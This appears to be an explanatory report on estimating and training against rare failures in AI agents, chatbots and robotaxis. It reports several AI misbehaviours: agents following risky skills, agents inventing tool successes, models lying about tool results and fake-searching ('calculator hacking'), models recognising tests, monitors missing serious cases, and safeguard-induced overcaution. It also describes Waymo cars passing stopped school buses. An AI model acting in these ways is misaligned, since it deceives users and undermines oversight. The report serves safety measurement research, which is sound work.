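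Noticing a danger didn't always stop a model from acting unsafely. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action in 26.6% of tasks, and in almost a third of those cases it had recognised the risk or warned about it too late.

### Why a planted hazard gives a conditional rate

Every OpenSkillRisk task contains a risky skill, so the 17.1% is the failure rate when such a skill is present. The rate across all real tasks also depends on how many of them contain a comparable hazard. If one in 1,000 does, the agent takes such an unsafe action in about 170 of every million tasks.

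The marketplace data can't supply this share. About 1% of the collected skills passed the first two filters, but that is a share of listings, not of use. One popular skill might be used for millions of tasks, while a malicious one might have no users. The filters could also have missed dangerous skills.

Even among tasks that use a risky skill, the benchmark's rate may be too high. The researchers revised tasks until the trial agent reached the dangerous step, but many real tasks that use the same skill would never reach it. In effect, they built a proposal distribution without importance weights, so nobody can convert the result into a real-world frequency. The rate could also be too low, because all the agents were told to put the user's goal above the skill's instructions and to consider that the user might not know about hidden risks. Agents without such instructions might fail more often.

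The missing frequency of hazards also matters when a developer chooses a safeguard. Liu and colleagues wrote a defensive skill that cut Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe actions from 20.5% to 7.2% of tasks when it was loaded before the risky skill. But in a separate test of four models on 40 harmless skills, loading the safeguard first made agents overcautious 22.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% when they could choose whether to load it. If only one task in 1,000 contains a hazard, the safeguard would prevent about 13 unsafe actions per 100,000 tasks and could disrupt thousands of harmless ones. The safeguard might still be worthwhile if an unsafe action could destroy a company's records.

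OpenSkillRisk counts unsafe runs but doesn't measure how much harm each failure would do. The mock services record what the agent tried to do, but nobody loses any data or money. An attempt to leak one password counts the same as an attempt to wipe a shared database, so a developer who wants to estimate expected harm needs separate evidence of how severe each would be.

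## What agents learn when training omits the rare event

Developers often train agents in the same kinds of simulators and sandboxes that they use for testing. Omitting an event from such an environment can therefore make the agent more dangerous, as well as making it look safer than it is.

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm makes better-rewarded actions more likely. If a situation never arises in training, the algorithm gets no information about how the agent should respond to it. The agent may still respond well because of what it learned elsewhere. For example, a language model is trained on text about accidental deletions before it is trained to use tools.

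An agent takes precautions in ordinary episodes, before it knows whether anything will go wrong, so it gets a training signal about them even if the rare event never occurs. In that case, it learns that precautions waste effort.

### A precaution that looks like waste

Suppose a precaution lowers an agent's reward by 1 unit per episode and prevents a loss of 100,000 units that would otherwise occur once in 10,000 episodes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 10 units per episode, so taking it raises the agent's reward by 9 units per episode on average.

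Now suppose a developer trains an agent for 10,000 episodes. The chance that the event never occurs is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%

In the 37% of runs where the rare event never occurs, a reckless policy earns 10,000 more than a cautious one, so an agent trained with a perfect algorithm will learn to skip the precaution. In the other 63%, the reckless policy saves 10,000 but loses at least 100,000. But an agent experiences that loss only if it skips the precaution in an episode where the event occurs. If it takes the precaution at random half the time, about 61% of runs contain no loss.

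Some training rewards penalise extra care directly. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents with a reward for completed tasks. The reward falls by 2 percentage points for each step beyond the twelfth, to a minimum of 30%. In a long task, an agent that checks an order twice before changing it loses reward unless the second check prevents a failure during training.

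The same problem arises in planning a telecommunications network. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) simulated a network between ten North American cities, where each link costs $500,000 a mile to build. Nine links are enough to connect all ten cities, so any more would be a waste of money if links never failed. But each link fails about once every four years, usually for around 12 hours. With only nine links, any failure cuts off part of the network and incurs large penalties.

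### When the test shares the omission

If the developer tests the reckless agent on 1,000 random episodes, there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't occur. When it doesn't, the reckless agent scores 1 unit more per episode than a cautious one. The event will be absent from both training and testing about a third of the time, even though both draw episodes with the correct probabilities.

If neither the training environment nor the test can produce the rare event, the reckless policy does better in both, so the two results appear to confirm each other. A developer who trains several agents and keeps the one with the best test score will also favour reckless agents.

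Testing an agent on new tasks can show whether it has memorised its training tasks, but if the new tasks come from the same simulator, they also lack the rare events missing from training.

A learned simulator can also leave out failures. *World Models Dream of Success (2026)* examines robot world models that are insensitive to failure, so they can predict success when the real robot would fail. If a robot is both trained and tested in such a model, the same false successes could be rewarded in training and then counted as passes in testing.

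In *CRRL (2026)*, a driving agent that had never experienced a recovery system taking control during training couldn't adapt when one did. With the same recovery system, an agent trained with such interventions travelled 83% farther and spent 83% less time stalled. The training method also differed in other ways, so exposure to interventions may not explain the whole improvement.

### Making the event common and correcting for it

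Frank and colleagues made link failures more common in their simulator and used importance weights to correct for the change. In the precaution example, the simulator could make the event occur in half of all episodes. Each of those episodes would get a weight of 0.0002, so a reckless agent's loss of 100,000 would count as 20, which averages to the correct 10 over all episodes. The chance of seeing no event in 20 episodes would fall to about one in a million.

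Their algorithm adjusts the event's frequency as it learns, according to how much the event contributes to the expected total reward. In the telecommunications network, it made each link fail about every 54 days, roughly 27 times as often as in reality. The algorithm's estimate of the nine-link network's value settled quickly. A standard learning method reached the same value much more slowly, with large swings in its estimate.

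They also tested the algorithm on small artificial problems with a one-in-1,000 event. The standard method had a larger error than the new one, even with 2,300 times as many simulated steps. These experiments measured how good a fixed policy was and did not test how well an agent would learn a better one.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) presents an algorithm that alternates between improving the agent's policy using importance weights and changing the simulator's settings to make the policy updates less noisy. The algorithm also adjusts the size of each policy update, because rare events with huge penalties would otherwise need a different learning rate from ordinary events.

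They tested it on a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted, changing when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. If the car did equally well in both kinds of episode, the rare ones would contribute about 91% of the expected penalty.

Over 48 runs, a standard method improved only in ordinary episodes, which contributed so little to the total that its overall performance barely changed. The new algorithm learned to make the rare event occur in about 80% of episodes and performed much better overall, although it learned more slowly in ordinary episodes. In another experiment, the new algorithm trained a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was only occasionally nearby, while the standard method failed to solve the task.

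Frank and colleagues had to specify which events were rare and important. Ciosek and Whiteson's algorithm can identify such an event itself, but only if some setting of the simulator can produce it. Both methods also require the event's true probability.

### Over-caution without the correction

If a developer makes the event occur in half of all episodes and doesn't correct for the higher frequency, the reckless policy appears to lose an average of 50,000 per episode instead of 10. The agent will then learn to take a precaution that costs 1,000 per episode, 100 times the average loss it prevents.

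The correction matters less if the agent can recognise the event in time to respond. How common ice is doesn't affect the best way to brake on visible ice, but it does affect whether to slow down in case there is ice around the next bend.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested a car both with and without the ability to recognise a rare episode. When it could recognise one, it could learn a separate response. Otherwise it needed a single policy for rare and ordinary episodes, and the right balance depended on how likely the rare event was and how large its penalties were.

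Developers often change frequencies without such a correction. Roboticists, for example, have used domain randomisation since at least 2017. They randomly vary features of a simulator, such as lighting or friction, in the hope that an agent that copes with all the variations will also cope with the real world. This can make unusual conditions common in training, but only those within the ranges the developer chose, so varying friction within the range for dry roads won't simulate ice.

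The test in *SafeExplorer (2026)* shared this limit. The researchers trained robots' recovery controllers from widely varied starting positions meant to imitate falls and other failures. They tested recovery from randomised starting positions that kept the robot face up, but a robot learning a new task could end up face down. The paper acknowledges that recovery is probably harder in use than in the test.

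### Training on the worst outcomes

Another remedy is to change the agent's objective from minimising its average loss across all episodes to minimising its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is its average loss in the worst episodes, up to a chosen share of the total.

In the precaution example, suppose the agent minimises its average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes (its CVaR). The reckless policy suffers the loss in a tenth of these episodes, so its CVaR is 10,000, while the cautious policy's is 1. This gives the agent a much stronger reason to take the precaution. But if the event never occurs in training, the reckless policy's CVaR is 0, and the cautious policy still looks worse by 1.

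CVaR can also make an agent too cautious. An agent minimising it would still accept the precaution that costs 1,000 per episode, because 1,000 is less than the CVaR of 10,000 without it. Some developers may want this, since a single loss of 100,000 could bankrupt a company, but it makes the average outcome much worse.

CVaR training also makes poor use of data. According to *Return Capping (2025)*, the usual methods discard all but the worst episodes. The paper proposes capping the credit a very good episode can receive, so that the algorithm can learn from every episode.

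In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used extreme value theory. Their algorithm fits a curve to all losses above a threshold and uses it to estimate the average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes. They trained two agents to trade a share in order to limit the losses from an option, a contract that becomes very costly if the share price suddenly jumps. One agent learned from the fitted curve and the other from the worst observed losses alone.

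On 100,000 ordinary price histories, the two agents had the same average error. On 3,000 histories from the most extreme 0.1%, the fitted curve reduced the average error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest error from 114 to 84. The advantage persisted when the training data was cut from 400,000 histories to 50,000. Because only one history in 1,000 is this extreme, an improvement of about 7.5 changes the overall average by less than 0.01. The training simulator already included the price jumps, so the experiment tested learning from scarce events rather than missing ones.

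Tail-weighted training can also make catastrophic outcomes more frequent. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response (2026)* tested agents that defend a simulated computer network. With CVaR training, a tail-weighted method, 9% of episodes were catastrophic, meaning that attackers controlled several machines, compared with 1.5% with a standard method. The paper suggests that training was too short to provide enough varied episodes. Agents with an explicit limit on operational cost had no catastrophic episodes in their evaluations but earned a lower average reward.

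### Teaching language-model agents to expect faults

*PALADIN (2025)* reports that training for language-model agents usually omits tool failures, and it describes agents that get stuck or invent a successful result when a tool fails. Several groups have since added such failures to reinforcement learning.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ambiguous or inconsistent users and with tools that returned errors, incomplete results or false information. They began training without these faults and added harder ones whenever the agent's success rate with faults came within 5 percentage points of its rate without them. At most half of the attempts at each task contained faults.

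The table shows how an agent based on Qwen3-8B performed on food-delivery tasks after different kinds of training:

| Training | Success with faults | Success without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No faults | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Faults in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Faults in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Faults in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

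Training agents with faults in every attempt was worse than training them without faults, even when the test contained faults. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents (2026)* suggests a reason. When 10% of tool calls failed during training, agents completed fewer tasks and so received fewer useful rewards, which made their learning slower and less steady. Lower failure rates did little harm.

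The mixed training did not make the agents obviously over-cautious. On retail tasks without faults, they made 6.7 tool calls on average, compared with 7.4 for agents trained without faults. However, their replies were about twice as long.

In the Bench2Robust experiments, agents faced situations where retrying could work, where they had to switch to another tool, or where the task was impossible. On new retail tasks with faults, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate from 20.1% to 26.4%. Giving the untrained model notes on how to recover from each fault raised the rate to 36.9%, and combining training and notes raised it to 40.8%. The success rate on tasks without faults hardly changed. Training alone raised success by only 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a set of function-calling tasks.

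Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave no reward for correctly giving up on an impossible task, because such a reward might have taught agents to stop too early. They also left impossible tasks out of the success test, since the benchmark's graders give no credit for stopping. The 40.8% result therefore provides no evidence that an agent will stop when continuing is pointless or harmful.

### Mining failures for more training

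Developers can also train on recorded failures, but a record of a failure doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. *LEAF (2026)* added failed attempts, labelled as failures, to the training data of two robot models. Of 31 test cases held out of training, one model then completed 2 within three attempts, down from 7, and the other completed 1, down from 6. The amount of training was fixed, so the models also trained less on successful attempts.

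*RoboCoEvo (2026)* instead trains robots on corrective actions. Its system varies each failure in a simulator and generates examples of how to recover. It trains the robot on these examples and the original demonstrations equally often, so that the robot doesn't forget its ordinary skills.

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, applies failure mining to recordings from vehicles. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Even if a driving system always fails in this situation, the failure adds to the average training loss only in proportion to the situation's tiny probability, so training does little to correct it.

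Their companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argues that rare situations are harder to learn than their low frequency alone suggests. If a situation occurs with probability p, the useful signal from it grows in proportion to p × T over T training steps. Common situations add random variation, because a driver can respond to them in several correct ways and the recordings show only one. This variation grows in proportion to √T. The signal therefore stands out only when T is at least proportional to 1/p², so a situation ten times rarer needs 100 times as much training. They derive this for a small, simplified network, and the exact relationship may not hold for real driving systems.

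Mobileye's AI system, Meteor, looks for failures that recur:

1. It examines a failure and suggests a cause, such as the driving system overlooking pedestrians whose legs are hidden.
2. It searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes.
3. It checks whether the driving system does significantly worse on these scenes than on average.
4. If so, it selects some of them for further training.

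A second tool, Genario, generates new versions of the scene with different weather, lighting or road layouts. Training then concentrates on the kind of scene with the highest average loss:

minimise, over driving systems, the maximum, over kinds of scene, of the average loss within that kind

Averaging within each kind of scene prevents one mislabelled image from dominating training. But the formula doesn't account for how often each kind occurs, so it could make agents overcautious in the same way as uncorrected oversampling.

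Meteor deliberately excludes "black swan" events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the term for failures caused by spurious artefacts, which it is sensible to exclude. But Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) uses it for real combinations of rare conditions that are practically unrepeatable. Excluding those may make training more efficient, but the events can still kill people. In Koopman's example of a car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, such one-off events account for almost all the danger.

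Meteor's search starts with failures in the training recordings, and Meteor must be able to describe each kind of failure in words. Genario can add variations of a known problem, but Meteor can't search for a situation that has never caused a recorded failure. If developers also built their safety tests from the scenes Meteor selects, both training and testing would omit such situations.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in presenting these tools as a solution. Three weeks after publishing the posts, it announced plans for its own robotaxi business, according to the news listing on its *Autonomous Driving* page. The posts explain how the tools work and show examples, but they don't report how much the tools reduced failures on the road or in an independent test.

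## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

Researchers usually check an estimate of rare failures against a simulator or a larger sample from the same test, but OpenAI has checked some of its estimates against real use. It replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the last reply, forecasts how often that model will misbehave, and compares the forecast with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the results for the GPT-5 series. Most forecasts were close for failures that occur at least a few times per 100,000 replies, but the method uses far too few replays to find much rarer ones.

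### From old conversations to a forecast

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write fixed instructions for an AI grader for each tracked behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
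5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. They left out business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the models directly and conversations with attached files, so the study covers few of the settings where a model could do lasting damage by itself.

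OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. The researchers then made the replays more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI's usual tests of disallowed content use difficult conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers compared how well these hard prompts and the replays predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in the next release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays gave the right direction 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

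The advantage on large changes comes from only five cases, because the two methods were both right or both wrong in the other eight. Three of the five concerned extremist content. No model in the comparison failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so the scores never changed and the researchers counted each prediction as wrong. The scores therefore did not reflect the rise in the real rate of extremist replies from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

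The replays also give an actual rate. Across the releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
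| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. They fell furthest behind that assumption on false statements of fact, followed by the browser behaviour. The scoring rule measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right, so common behaviours affect the average most. The replays' improvement on lying about tools counted about 70 times as much as their improvement on extremism.

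For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays came closer to the new rate than the old rate did. This comparison favours the replays, because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and a developer can't know before release which those will be.

The replays predicted the rates of 6 of 9 behaviours more accurately than estimates from the hard prompts did. The p-value for this comparison was 0.13 for the forecasts made before release, 0.006 for the updated ones and 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates. They made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the last result as confirmation.

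The forecasts also tended to underestimate how common behaviours would be after release. Twelve of the 20 were too low, five of them by more than a factor of two. Seven were too high, all by less than a factor of 1.5.

### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much more accurate forecast.

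To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between those replays and real use must come from the replay system, because the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing replays of GPT-5.2's conversations with replays of GPT-5.4's shows the effect of the change in conversations. Nearly all of the largest errors came from the replay system. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

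The researchers suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live service, which they have since fixed. If so, the old conversations gave the model chances to misbehave, but this fidelity gap changed how it responded.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search of the replays would have caught it before release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that they looked for in retrospect.

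### Replays rarely look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. The researchers looked for signs of this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people would oversee or grade it.

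| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

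The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from the traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations.

This is good evidence that replays lack the usual giveaways, but it doesn't measure how much those giveaways change behaviour. The copy read the finished conversation and had been asked to look for a test, while the model that wrote the replies had not been asked to look for one. On SWE-Bench, the copy recognised every test, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. A model could also recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI reports separately that recognising tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests that judge models by their behaviour.

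The averages also provide little information about rare conversations. If one opening in 100,000 gives the model a chance to do serious harm, and its replay always looks like a test, that would raise the share classified as tests by at most 0.001 percentage points.

In these replays, the model mentioned alignment tests less than half as often as in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to unexpected events, such as tool errors or a file that changes after the model reads it. Such events make models suspect a test and seem to be less common in replays without simulated tools. If so, the absence of some of these events is part of why the replays look slightly less like tests than real use does.

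### A failure once in ten million conversations

The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and say that a million replays would probably not include it. The chance of missing it is:

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

Testers would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Yet a service that handled ten billion conversations would have about 1,000 such failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and says red-teaming and other targeted tests remain necessary for rarer risks.

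The comparison after release has the same weakness. The researchers checked the forecasts for GPT-5.4 against about 700,000 real conversations. There was a 93% chance that a one-in-10-million failure would not appear in any of them. The forecast and observed rates would then both be zero and appear to agree perfectly. The rarest of the 20 behaviours in that check occurred about twice per 100,000 replies, over 200 times as often as the one-in-10-million failure.

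The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has an even higher threshold. The researchers assumed it would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. If so, finding none is evidence only against new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 conversations.

Similar limits apply to the replays of internal coding sessions, which used simulated tools. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a monitor rated the severity of misbehaviour in these replays from 0 to 4. It rated 0.01% of the replays at level 3 and none at level 4. If there were about 120,000 replays, as in the study of simulated tools, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 40,000 for the rate of level 4 failures.

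That bound also depends on the monitor recognising the failure. OpenAI tested this by removing one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the known level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed an unfamiliar kind of serious failure even if a replay had produced it.

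### Replaying risky conversations more often

As a remedy, the researchers propose stratified sampling. The developer sorts real conversations into groups (strata) by how risky they look, replays more from the risky groups, and then corrects for having done so:

estimated failure rate = Σ (group's share of real conversations) × (failure rate in its replays)

The shares serve the same purpose as importance weights. Suppose failures occur in one conversation in 10 million, all of them among the one in 10,000 that a classifier marks as risky. The failure rate among risky conversations is then one in 1,000, so 100,000 replays would produce about 100 failures, enough for a relative standard error of about 10%. Getting that many failures by replaying conversations at random would take about a billion replays. The classifier would still have to scan about a billion real conversations to find 100,000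 different risky ones, but scanning can take much less compute than generating and grading new replies.

As with other forms of importance sampling, the estimate will usually be too low if many failures happen in conversations that the classifier rates as safe. This is a real danger for a new model, because a classifier trained on old failures may miss the conversations that cause new ones.

Pinterest uses a related method to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which has run daily for over a year, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It is more likely to select posts that many people saw and that a model scored as risky, then uses weights to correct for this. Every post in the day's records has some chance of selection, so poor risk scores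 make the estimate noisier, but any violation can still be sampled. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches, using groups to protect against unreliable risk scores and weights to find more failures within each group.

Better sampling doesn't remove the grader's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. A developer can subtract the false alarms only after measuring their rate very precisely.

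The comparison after release can't reveal such mistakes either, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after. If a grader misses half of all failures in both the replays and real use, the forecast can match the observed rate while both are half the true rate.

OpenAI has also described LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick valuable conversations for safety tests. It could help testers find the risky groups, but to estimate a failure rate from the results, they would also need to know how likely the method was to pick each conversation.

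### What old conversations can't contain

Stratified sampling can only select from conversations that have already happened. The researchers acknowledge that it would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out. In September, for example, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. If no earlier product had let an agent manage someone's accounts for weeks, no old conversation would begin in the third week of such a task, and reweighting the old conversations couldn't fix that coverage gap.

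A new model can also create new situations within an ordinary chat. Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do five messages later. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for common behaviours, but a rare failure might occur only after a particular series of exchanges that the old model never started.

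People also use chatbots differently over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers now think forecasts should draw on the most recent conversations. That should help with gradual changes, but even recent conversations won't include uses of a feature that hasn't launched yet.

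### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers tried the method on 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

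*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An auditor could therefore distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often could not tell whether a rate had doubled.

For the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably explain much of this difference, because the average error across all forms of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat is also poorly suited to studying agents, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

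Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader often needs the reasoning to tell whether the model knew it was unsure.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation is that models have general tendencies that affect their behaviour both in ordinary conversations and when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another, that common faults such as inventing facts or complying too readily largely determine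 the Petri scores too. If that is right, a model could come first in both rankings even if it had the worst rare failures.

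## What robotaxi fleets have met on public roads

Robotaxi crashes leave a more detailed public record than chatbot failures, because companies in the US must report them. Cars from Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet, crash much less often per mile than human drivers. But between December 2025 and July 2026, Waymo filed three recalls for failures that its crash rates barely reflect.

### Crashes by severity

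Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same five areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and adjusts for which parts of each area Waymo's cars use most.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
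| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row compares about 3 Waymo crashes with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. For the second row, Waymo raised the human rate to allow for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three quarters.

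Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The latest, which covers 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### The insurance institute's count

Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions to deal with this difference.

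Researchers started with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed about a quarter, mostly because the incident wasn't on a public road, a person was driving or the event didn't amount to a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

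Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. That was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

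The judgements were subjective, though counting every "maybe" as reportable probably made Waymo look slightly worse. Other limitations could favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashed cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The figures for human drivers in San Francisco cover a much larger area than Waymo operated in, and the mileage data didn't allow adjustment for weather or time of day.

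The result applies only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues also counted 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise without its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

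### Too few miles to compare deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in 50 million miles of driving, but that is a short distance for such a rare event. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of completing 50 million miles without one.

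Waymo's later total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million death-free miles in the RAND calculation, but far below the 8.8 billion needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total also combines many versions of the software and several generations of hardware, but the RAND calculation assumes a system that doesn't change.

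### Driving past stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving past them.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. As a result, the software in some cars determined that the car was in a priority vehicle's way and should move on.

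Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in these events. They validated a fix and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. None of these events affected the crash rates, because there were no collisions.

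The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the faulty update. If Waymo is right that the update introduced the fault, the fault could not have appeared during those miles. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district listed 19 violations. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received the updates. In one case, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

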